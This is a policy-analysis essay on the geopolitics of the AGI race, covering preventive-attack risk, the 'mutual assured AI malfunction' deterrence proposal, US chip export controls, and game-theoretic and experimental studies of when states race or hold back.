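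In the RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. They still judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. One reason, judging by the table, is that a single favorable condition can be enough to remove the case for attack.

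They also think a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. A state that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose and might be able to attack more easily and effectively, even though the state without AGI has more to fear.

### What leaders believe

Leaders base the decision on their own estimates of all four variables, and those estimates may be wrong. In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that the real pace and effects of AGI matter less for stability than what leaders expect them to be. A government that fears a rival will soon be able to disarm it with a first strike could attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

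*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised on an imagined AGI crisis. Those who saw a first-mover advantage in AGI wanted a more aggressive response. Participants in an exercise risk nothing, so this is weak evidence of how such beliefs affect real leaders. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a similar pattern in war, where real advantages from striking first are very rare but states often think they exist.

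LawAI, a think tank, says many leaders already expect AGI to be militarily decisive. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the advantage of getting AGI first is easy to overstate, because armies adapt and the usual obstacles to a decisive victory would remain. It concludes that states would have little incentive for preventive war, but only to the extent that policymakers share this view.

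Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead to avoid overselling what AGI could do in war. He doubts that the US government could do this, since companies have strong incentives to make big promises when seeking investment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, but that not telling them would leave them unprepared.

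One of the three ways Mueller describes to avert an attack is "protect and preempt", which makes an attack less likely to succeed, mainly by hiding, hardening or duplicating the targets. The state pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can still choose a target that remains exposed. It can also include destroying the other side's means of attack first, which could start the war the state wants to avoid.

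"Threaten and respond" relies on retaliation. Threatening to destroy one of the attacker's data centers for each one lost may not deter an attack, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept the exchange. A threat to answer a cyberattack with something much worse, such as nuclear war, is hard to believe. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, which is difficult with sabotage.

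"Reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive, perhaps through shared technology or more openness. In the example, the first state would have no reason to attack if its rival could guarantee it 45 after the shift. The commitment problem makes such guarantees difficult, so Mueller prefers benefits that continue only as long as both sides behave. A government also sometimes has to choose between approaches, because a data center that is easy to destroy may reassure a rival but also tempt it to attack.

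### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence will survive

The example assumes that AGI would help the rival win a war. Fearon's 2025 paper, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not help an attacker defeat a state with well-protected nuclear weapons. To escape retaliation, the attacker would have to destroy all of those weapons at once or stop every one that the defender used.

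A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. Meanwhile, the defender could add decoys and isolate its command systems from outside networks.

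Perfect missile defense would face similar problems, and it would not stop bombs delivered without missiles. A threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy cities or release underwater drones near enemy ports. Fearon points to Poseidon, a long-range Russian nuclear torpedo, as a sign that states already look for ways around missile defense.

Fearon uses North Korea to show that economic size matters little once a state has nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it fairly secure against invasion. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. An economic boom from AGI would not change that. In the numerical example, the most the rival would concede on a vital matter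 would stay close to 60, and the first state would have no reason to attack.

This argument is a good answer to a nuclear power that fears conquest, but it doesn't address other fears. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state take less vital territory, or help China disable US forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. The argument also offers little reassurance to states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

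Leaders who are wrong about AGI may still act on their beliefs. Part of Fearon's argument applies even to them. Their rival's nuclear weapons work today, so attacking now would be extremely dangerous whatever AGI may do later. But leaders who expect to lose their own deterrent soon might decide to act while they still have it. Brundage warns that they could feel an "imperative to strike first". Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and expects states to protect their weapons better instead. He adds that these measures could create risks too, and that mutual fear in an intense crisis would be more dangerous than a planned attack.

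### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of preventive attack to keep the race under control. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. Each state would hold back because it expected to be sabotaged. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

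Belief about danger matters here, unlike in the earlier example. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. Suppose the first state in the example also expects to lose 10 from an uncontrolled AI if its rival builds one, and an attack would prevent that loss. Attacking is then worthwhile once the chance of a shift exceeds 50 percent, down from 67 percent. So fear of AI can make a government more aggressive toward a rival's project even if it makes that government more careful with its own.

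In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the state that might sabotage it. The roles could equally be reversed.

The first premise is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. An AI that automated AI research could turn a small lead into an enormous one, and an AI that escaped American control would be no better for China. Delaney's reasons against the premise are that nuclear deterrence would be hard to overcome and that many influential people in China doubt today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Delaney gives the premise about a 70 percent chance of being true. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to be gradual and uneven, so that no single moment gives one country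 absolute dominance. He finds little sign so far that either government thinks such a moment is near.

The second premise is that China will then use sabotage to delay American AI development by at least six months. Its options range from cyberattacks and cutting cables to assassinations, missile strikes and even high-altitude nuclear explosions. The argument for this premise is again based on the commitment problem, since the United States could hardly bind itself to respect China's independence after gaining overwhelming power.

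Most of the published objections concern this step. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be good enough to justify a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress, and finds no clear red line that a state could monitor. China might also prefer to copy American advances, in which case sabotaging them would undermine its own plan.

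Delaney collects several replies. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian jet must do before the alliance shoots it down, but the uncertainty makes Russia more careful. A state could also show its rival where the limits are by starting with small cyberattacks and escalating gradually. There may be many targets, but the computing power for the largest training runs is still concentrated. This last reply is weaker if developers spread their training across many sites. Delaney gives the second premise about a 60 percent chance of being true.

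The third premise is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating AI, and that a China worried enough to attack would probably agree to limit its own development too. But the US government might think China was bluffing, move its AI training to protected underground sites, or refuse to look weak. Delaney again gives the premise about a 60 percent chance of being true.

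Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 percent. The result would be 15 percent if each were 10 points lower and 39 percent if each were 10 points higher, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The estimates are also not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response.

Another objection is that MAIM might work as described and still be a bad idea. Mazarr thinks it reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace because both sides could retaliate after any attack, so neither gained by attacking first. MAIM instead depends on a constant threat to attack first. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a mistake about the other's progress could start a war. A state that thought it could finish building its AI before anyone attacked would also have a reason to hurry.

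These are strong reasons against promoting MAIM, but they do not show that states will avoid it. Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game in which mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when the players meet only once. Adding shared risks such as misuse and loss of control to the model can make cooperation possible.

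Critics of MAIM would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their societies harder to harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. MAIM and resilience lead to opposite advice about data centers. Someone who wanted MAIM to work would put data centers in remote places, leave them open to sabotage, and not aim for security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic would need help from governments to reach that level of security.

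### Chip controls as a milder response

A government that fears a shift in power can also try to slow it without force. On October 7, 2022, almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips to China. The department said China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights.

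Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason in a speech three weeks earlier. He said the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Both reasons are about power, and neither depends on AGI or on the fear that AI might escape control.

The policy changed several times after that. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that stayed within the limits, and the Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending license requirements to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May. In April 2025 the Trump administration also blocked sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia made for China, then allowed them again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued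 that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue.

Chinese firms first responded to the controls by buying chips early. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new restrictions. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 of the slower chips that the United States had banned in 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier in 2024 that the shortage of advanced chips was a bigger problem than money. This suggests that the controls constrained the company but also gave it a strong reason to use its chips more efficiently.

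The Chinese government retaliated and tried to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. It required export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, from August 2023, and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced further chip controls. In May 2024 it set up a third state fund for the chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. China had been trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls probably strengthened this policy more than they caused it.

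Analysts disagree about how much the controls slow China. Vaynman and Volpe expect major powers to reach important AI milestones within a short time of each other, and say recent competition supports this view despite the controls. Delaney thinks a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. If Delaney is right, the controls could increase the fear behind MAIM, because China would have less hope of catching up peacefully. Hendrycks and his co-authors want both to restrict the spread of advanced chips and to deter a bid for dominance, and these aims may conflict.

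Chinese companies also found that they could rent time on restricted chips in data centers abroad instead of importing them. In November 2026 the United States extended its controls to such remote access.

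## When racing is rational and when restraint is

A government that restricts a rival's access to chips still has to decide how fast to develop AI itself. That decision is easiest to analyze for two countries that agree about how dangerous AGI is.

### The RAND model

In the model that Abraham and colleagues built at RAND, two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. A country can develop AGI at a normal pace, or it can race by moving resources from safety work to speed. One of the two is certain to get AGI first. Four quantities determine what each can expect:

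- A is the value of getting AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second, for example by adopting what the other country built.
- x is the chance that a country which holds back comes first anyway when its rival races. It is less than one-half.
- c is the shared catastrophe cost, which both countries pay if either of them races.

Suppose coming first is worth 100 (A), coming second is worth 20 (B), and a careful country has a 30 percent chance (x) of beating a rival that races. If both countries hold back, they have even chances of coming first, so each can expect 60. If only one races, it can expect 76, before subtracting any loss from catastrophe, and its careful rival can expect 44. If both race, each can again expect 60, minus the loss from catastrophe.

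Before that cost, racing is worth 16 to a country whatever its rival does, because it raises 60 to 76 or 44 to 60. This racing gain, k, is:

k = (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.2 × 80 = 16

Here are the full payoffs if the catastrophe cost is 10, with Country 1's payoff first:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Country 1 races | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

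This is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whether the other country holds back (66 against 60) or races (50 against 34). Both race and get 50 instead of 60. If the cost is 25, the payoffs become:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
| Country 1 races | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

This is a coordination game. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 60 by holding back too and 51 by racing, so joint restraint is stable. Joint racing is also stable, but it gives each country only 35.

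The game changes from one kind to the other where c equals k. A country that races against a careful rival gains k but causes a catastrophe loss, c, that neither would otherwise suffer. If the rival races, the country suffers c whatever it does, so c does not affect its choice, as in Tan's model.

With a catastrophe cost of 25, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 64 percent likely to do the same. In general this threshold is k/c, so it falls to 32 percent at a cost of 50 and 10 percent at a cost of 160. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier, because the countries need less trust in each other. But joint racing remains stable at any cost, because a country whose rival races does better by racing too. With a cost of 1,000, that country expects −940 if it races and −956 if it holds back.

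Governments could also reduce the gain from racing by sharing the benefits of AGI, which would make second place worth more, or by making safety work faster, which would give a careful country a better chance of coming first. If second place were worth 60 instead of 20, or if a careful country still had a 40 percent chance of coming first, k would fall to 8. Either change would turn the first table into a coordination game without making anyone more afraid of AGI.

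The cost c combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* separates the two and assumes that if both sides hold back, nobody builds superintelligence. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the contest becomes a coordination game once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. How bad it would be to lose to the other side does not affect this threshold.

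The more a country fears losing, the more it needs to trust its rival before holding back. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back once it thinks its rival is 44 percent likely to do so. If losing is three times as bad, that threshold rises to 62 percent. An American leader who dreads a Chinese victory might therefore accept the post's argument and still decide to race.

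### Repeated play and interim profits

Because governments can change their AI plans every year, Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated game in which AGI may arrive in each round. If it does not, the countries collect interim profits from the AI they already have and choose again.

Suppose first that each country picks one course and keeps to it. Let q be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, h the interim profit when both hold back, and r the profit of a country that races alone. Joint restraint is stable if:

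(1 − q)(h − r) > q(k − c)

With a 10 percent chance of AGI each round and a catastrophe loss of 10, a country will hold back only if doing so earns it at least 0.67 more per round than racing alone. With a loss of 25, it will hold back even if racing alone earns it up to 1 more per round. That margin shrinks to about 0.09 if the chance of AGI is 1 percent per round.

If AGI is a long way off, the profits earned before it arrives matter more. This favors restraint only if restraint is more profitable than racing. A country that races may well have better products to sell in the meantime, in which case a long wait makes restraint harder.

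Countries can also react to each other. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, both hold back until one of them races, and then both race until AGI arrives. If the cost is again 10 and there are no interim profits, a country that breaks the agreement gains 16 only if AGI arrives in that round. The chance of that is 10%, so the expected gain is 1.6. Otherwise, the country eventually loses 10 in the race that follows. It does better to keep the agreement, although racing was the dominant choice when the countries chose only once.

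The threat works in this example as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below c/k, or 62.5 percent. As AGI gets close, a country has more to gain from racing and its rival has less time to respond. If both know which round will be the last, both will race in it. Neither then has anything to lose by racing one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each round before that, so both race from the start.

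Profits earned before AGI arrives can also make the threat of joint racing ineffective. Suppose the countries expect nine rounds before AGI and each earns 5 per round when both hold back. If each would earn 7 per round when both race, joint racing would bring each an extra 18 before AGI. That is more than each would lose in the catastrophe, so neither would fear joint racing as a punishment. Alphabet is burning so much cash that racing may currently be less attractive than in this example.

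The grim trigger is also hard to use in practice, because each country must notice when the other starts racing and a single false alarm would start a permanent race. The model assumes that racing changes who gets AGI first but not when it arrives, so restraint in the model gives no extra time for safety research. Including that benefit would make restraint look better.

Repetition does not always help in other models. Root finds that it worsens the rivalry between the United States and China, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of striking first.

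### When one country should hold back alone

In the RAND model, one country racing is enough to incur the full catastrophe cost, c, even if a country that holds back gets AGI first. Suppose instead that the harm follows only if the winner raced. A country that holds back against a racer then has a 30 percent chance of winning and preventing the catastrophe. If c is 60, its expected payoff is 44 − 42 = 2 from holding back and 60 − 60 = 0 from racing. Under this assumption, it should hold back whatever its rival does.

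With this change, racing dominates if the cost is below about 23, restraint dominates if it is above about 53, and both outcomes are stable in between. So whether a country should ever slow down alone depends partly on whether a careful winner could protect everyone from a careless country that finishes second.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries competing for superintelligence and assumes that the race ends when one of them wins. One country, the frontrunner, may be ahead of the other, the laggard, and each either races or pauses. A pause slows a country down but does not take it out of the contest, so one of them still wins even if both pause. In this respect, a pause is closer to RAND's normal pace than to a real moratorium.

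A country that pauses and wins always keeps control of its AI. If it raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe for both sides. The best choice then depends mainly on three things:

- the capability gap, which determines how likely the frontrunner is to win if both do the same;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, if a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, if the loser gets nothing;
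- the cost of lost control, measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

Different combinations lead to what the paper calls four worlds. If the loser gets nothing and luck plays only a small part, its formulas give the following ranges for the cost of lost control:

| World | What the countries do | If they are level | If the frontrunner has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | both race | below 1.6 | below 1.0 |
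| Trust | both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion | the frontrunner pauses, the laggard races | does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.7 |

Trust is the familiar coordination game, and Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma. Subversion is a new case, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. A frontrunner with a 90 percent chance of winning has little to gain from racing, so it pauses even if it fears only a moderate catastrophe. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent by racing while the frontrunner pauses. It will accept the 15 percent risk of losing control unless that loss would be more than 3.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

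A large lead makes the leader more careful and the laggard more reckless. A leader that wants both sides to pause could make losing less terrible, perhaps by promising to respect the laggard's independence. When two countries are evenly matched, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.8. But the commitment problem makes such promises hard to believe.

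Uncertainty also has a large effect. Doubling it in the formulas makes a joint pause stable above 0.8 and the only stable outcome above 2.2, down from 8.9. This quantity measures luck, because one of the two countries always wins in the formulas, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. When luck matters more, racing improves a country's odds of winning less.

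Both models have only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that a pause would be rational in fewer cases if there were more players. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms shift effort from safety to speed when the same resources are split among more of them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk depending on how many firms there are.

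### The 15 percent risk and the evidence of rising concern

The 15 percent figure is higher than its sources support. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control. If about half of a group says "at least 10 percent", the typical answer is around 10 percent, and the paper gives a typical estimate of about 5 percent for extinction.

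The surveys asked about the danger from AI in general, but the model requires an estimate of the extra danger from racing instead of pausing. A researcher might put the total risk at 15 percent and think that a pause would remove only a third of it.

Assuming a risk lower than 15 percent makes a joint pause harder to sustain in one respect and easier in another. If racing carried a risk of 5 percent, two evenly matched countries could sustain a pause only if the harm from losing control exceeded 2.9, up from 1.6. But a pause would become the only stable outcome at 5.2 instead of 8.9, because the formulas tie a country's gain in speed to the risk it takes, so a racer would gain less. Someone who doubts the 15 percent figure therefore has more reason to doubt the exact borders between the four worlds than to doubt that the four worlds exist.

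Roussel and colleagues accept that conditions for a moratorium are poor now, but argue that they are improving because people increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence, mostly from 2023 and 2024, includes open letters from researchers, polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the founding of government AI safety institutes. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized some of these letters and campaigns against superintelligence.

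American polls show a big rise in worry about AI during 2023 and no clear trend since. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent by early August 2023, and was still 52 percent in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts the share who think AI does more harm than good at 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Among young adults, however, worry has kept growing in both polls.

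Those questions cover many concerns, from jobs to privacy. Fear of extinction fits the model better, and it has not risen steadily either. In 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June (YouGov 2025).

People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction may still not press their government about it. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of American voters thought this outcome was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

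In the model, the decision depends on how much the person making it fears a catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, and that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control in a speech. Yet President Trump and Chinese authorities were dismissing safety fears in September 2026. Public statements are a poor guide to how much these leaders would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

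### A laboratory race

Few researchers have tested how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them, and had each run an imaginary technology company. They analyzed the choices of 338 people.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

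A winner who had always played Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the group. The risk was half as large for a winner who had played Unsafe half the time.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90 percent than at 60. A separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

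Game theory may explain this. If players had to choose once between always Safe and always Unsafe, two outcomes would be stable at any maximum risk between about 52 and 92 percent: both players choosing Safe, or both choosing Unsafe. The 60 and 90 percent groups were therefore both playing a coordination game, and they lost a lot by playing it badly. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 27 each in the 60 percent group and 7 each in the 90 percent group.

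Players seemed to respond to their rivals. After a rival's Unsafe move, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high. The effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more aggressive throughout.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. In one of the full statistical models, each step a player fell behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third if both players had just played Safe. The effect was no longer significant when the player's first move was left out of the model. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

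The design also made perfect safety hard to sustain. A player who chose Unsafe once and Safe from then on would finish half a step ahead of a player who always chose Safe, at very little risk. Most importantly, a reckless winner lost its own money but did not harm the rival, who could avoid all risk by losing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a shared catastrophe, where coming second offers no protection.

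### Role-played races, 2020–2024

Earlier evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as the United States, China and large technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions played between September 2020 and July 2024. On each turn, the teams chose policies and divided up their AI research, and they could keep some of these choices secret. If a team deployed AI powerful enough to transform society, a dice roll helped decide whether it was safe.

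No team delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern, although the person running the game explicitly offered that choice in almost every session. Many players knew a lot about AI risk, and teams playing companies often lectured governments about safety while neglecting it themselves. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then sometimes asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Some players paused earlier, before the most advanced AI was within reach, and those games often ended better. This fits the repeated version of the RAND model, in which restraint is easiest to maintain while AGI is still far away.

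The game may have pushed players toward racing. Its designers gave teams victory conditions, made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and had companies pull ahead unless governments acted. A team on its last turn also risked nothing by seeing whether its AI was safe, because it had no later turns to protect. The same people ran the sessions and later wrote the paper, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

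### What players can show about states

One doubt about such studies is that ordinary people may not think like leaders. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and the public, and found that the two groups responded differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) argue in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that this similarity may be less impressive than it seems, because an experiment that has no effect on either group will also make them look alike. In their own analysis, however, they found a strong link between the political attitudes of elites and the public.

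The laboratory race is reasonable evidence that people tend to respond to recklessness with recklessness, and leaders may share that tendency. But it cannot show how often states will act on it, because a president has advisers, intelligence reports and months to decide, and must also deal with a legislature, companies and the next election. Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party's wish to stay in power can conflict with the country's long-term interest. Their own model ignores this conflict because it treats each state as one rational actor.

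Role-playing includes some of this politics, but the players bring their own ideas of how each government behaves. Most of the sessions took place in Britain and the United States, and many participants were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Teams playing China often took safety seriously, but this was mainly evidence of what Western players thought China would do.

The players in the laboratory also saw their exact risk on the screen in every round, information that no government has.

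## What disagreement about the danger does to the choice

The RAND model assumes that both countries see the danger from AGI alike. Abraham and colleagues leave differing perceptions and private information to future work. Their game is easy to extend to cover both, though the extensions here are illustrations, not RAND results. They keep the earlier values: coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and racing gains a country 16 before it counts any catastrophe.

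### One country that is not worried

Suppose Country 1 puts the catastrophe cost at 10, Country 2 puts it at 25, and each knows what the other thinks. By their own estimates, with Country 1's payoff first, they can expect:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 34, 51 |
| Country 1 races | 66, 19 | 50, 35 |

As with the two firms of 2015, the less worried side races whatever its rival does. It gets 66 from racing against 60 from holding back if the rival holds back, and 50 against 34 if the rival races. Country 2 then gets 35 from racing and 19 from holding back, so it races too, although it values joint restraint at 60. Someone who watched both countries race might wrongly conclude that neither was worried.

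Both countries end up worse off than under joint restraint, whichever of them is right about the danger. Joint restraint would have given each country 60, but each ends up with 35 if the true cost is 25, or 50 if it is 10.

Making Country 2 more worried would not help, because if one country races, the other does better by racing too, however bad the catastrophe. New evidence of danger changes the outcome only if it persuades Country 1, which need not become as worried as Country 2. Joint restraint becomes stable once Country 1 puts the harm above 16. It would also be stable, without any change in beliefs, if second place were worth more than 50. Alternatively, Country 2 could pay Country 1 slightly more than 6 to hold back and still be much better off, provided it could check that Country 1 did so.

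### Two worried countries that doubt each other

Now suppose both countries put the cost at 25, but neither knows this about the other. As before, racing gains a country 16 but adds a catastrophe loss only if its rival holds back. If q is the chance, in one country's view, that its rival will race, holding back is better when:

25 × (1 − q) > 16

This holds while q is below 36 percent, which corresponds to the earlier 64 percent threshold. In general, the limit is 1 − k/c. So if each country thought there was a 40 percent chance that the other was unworried, both would race, even though both would prefer joint restraint.

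A much smaller chance can have the same effect, because each country also has to consider how its rival will react to the same doubts. Suppose each thinks the other's estimate of the cost could be any of these:

| Estimate of the cost | Chance that the rival holds it | Highest q at which such a country holds back | q if all less worried countries race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | always races | 0% |
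| 17 | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| 20 | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| 25 | 60% | 36% | 40% |

Only a country that puts the cost at 10 would race even if it were sure the other would hold back. A country that puts the cost at 17 holds back only if the chance that the other races is no more than 6 percent. That chance is at least 10 percent, so it races too. This raises the chance of facing a racer to 25 percent, which is enough to make a country that puts the cost at 20 race. The chance then rises to 40 percent, and a country that puts the cost at 25 races as well. Every country therefore races, even though there is an 81 percent chance that both would prefer joint restraint.

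If the second estimate were 18 instead of 17, a country that held it could accept an 11 percent chance of facing a racer, so neither it nor any more worried country would need to race. Everyone racing would still be a stable outcome, but joint restraint would become possible for nine countries in ten. A slight change of view in a barely worried country can therefore affect what all the others do.

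Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved that this kind of mistrust can spread to everyone, however little of it there is at first. In their model, two countries each decide whether to build new weapons. A country gains a little if only it arms and loses a lot if only the other does. Each country is also reluctant to arm, for financial, political or moral reasons, and only it knows how reluctant it is.

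Suppose a country gains 1 by arming alone and loses 100 if it is unarmed against an armed rival, and each country's reluctance to arm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80. A country arms regardless of its rival only if its reluctance is below 1, which has a 1.25 percent chance. But a 1.25 percent chance of losing 100 is enough to make a country with a reluctance of 2 arm as well. The chance of facing an armed rival is then 2.8 percent, so slightly more reluctant countries arm too. The chance rises to 4.7 percent, 7.1 percent and 10 percent, and after 14 steps every country arms. These are steps in reasoning, so all of them can happen before anyone has built a weapon.

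The spread of fear depends on having enough countries at every level of reluctance. Baliga and Sjöström express this as a "multiplier condition". Everyone arms if, for every level of reluctance, the chance that a rival is less reluctant, multiplied by the loss from being unarmed, is at least as large as that level. In the example, a country with a reluctance of 40 has a 50 percent chance of meeting a less reluctant rival. Multiplying that chance by the loss of 100 gives 50, which is more than 40. If countries with low reluctance were much rarer, the spread could stop partway.

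It also stops if just one country's preferences are common knowledge. A country that could prove its reluctance would remove its rival's reason to arm in self-defense, and could then expect most possible rivals to hold back.

In the model, one country's reluctance is independent of the other's. This assumption fits beliefs about AI imperfectly, because both governments can read the same research and may become worried together. Baliga and Sjöström expect their result to hold under some shared influence, as long as large differences remain.

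### When talk alone helps

Rivals can talk before they decide, but promises that nobody enforces are easy to doubt. Every country wants its rival to hold back, including a country that plans to arm, so all of them have a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an outcome in which such talk prevents most arms races. Countries behave as follows:

- those most eager to arm sound friendly, then arm if the rival sounds friendly too;
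- those fairly eager to arm talk tough;
- the rest, who are reluctant, sound friendly and hold back if the rival does too.

A fairly eager country talks tough because it mainly wants to do the same as its rival, and talking tough lets it find out what the rival will do. If both talk tough, each recognizes the other as willing to hold back and neither arms, but if only one does, both arm.

Tough talk also helps the reluctant countries, because it identifies the fairly eager ones, through which mistrust spreads. A friendly message can then come only from a reluctant country or from one of the most eager. If the most eager are rare, a reluctant country can risk trusting it.

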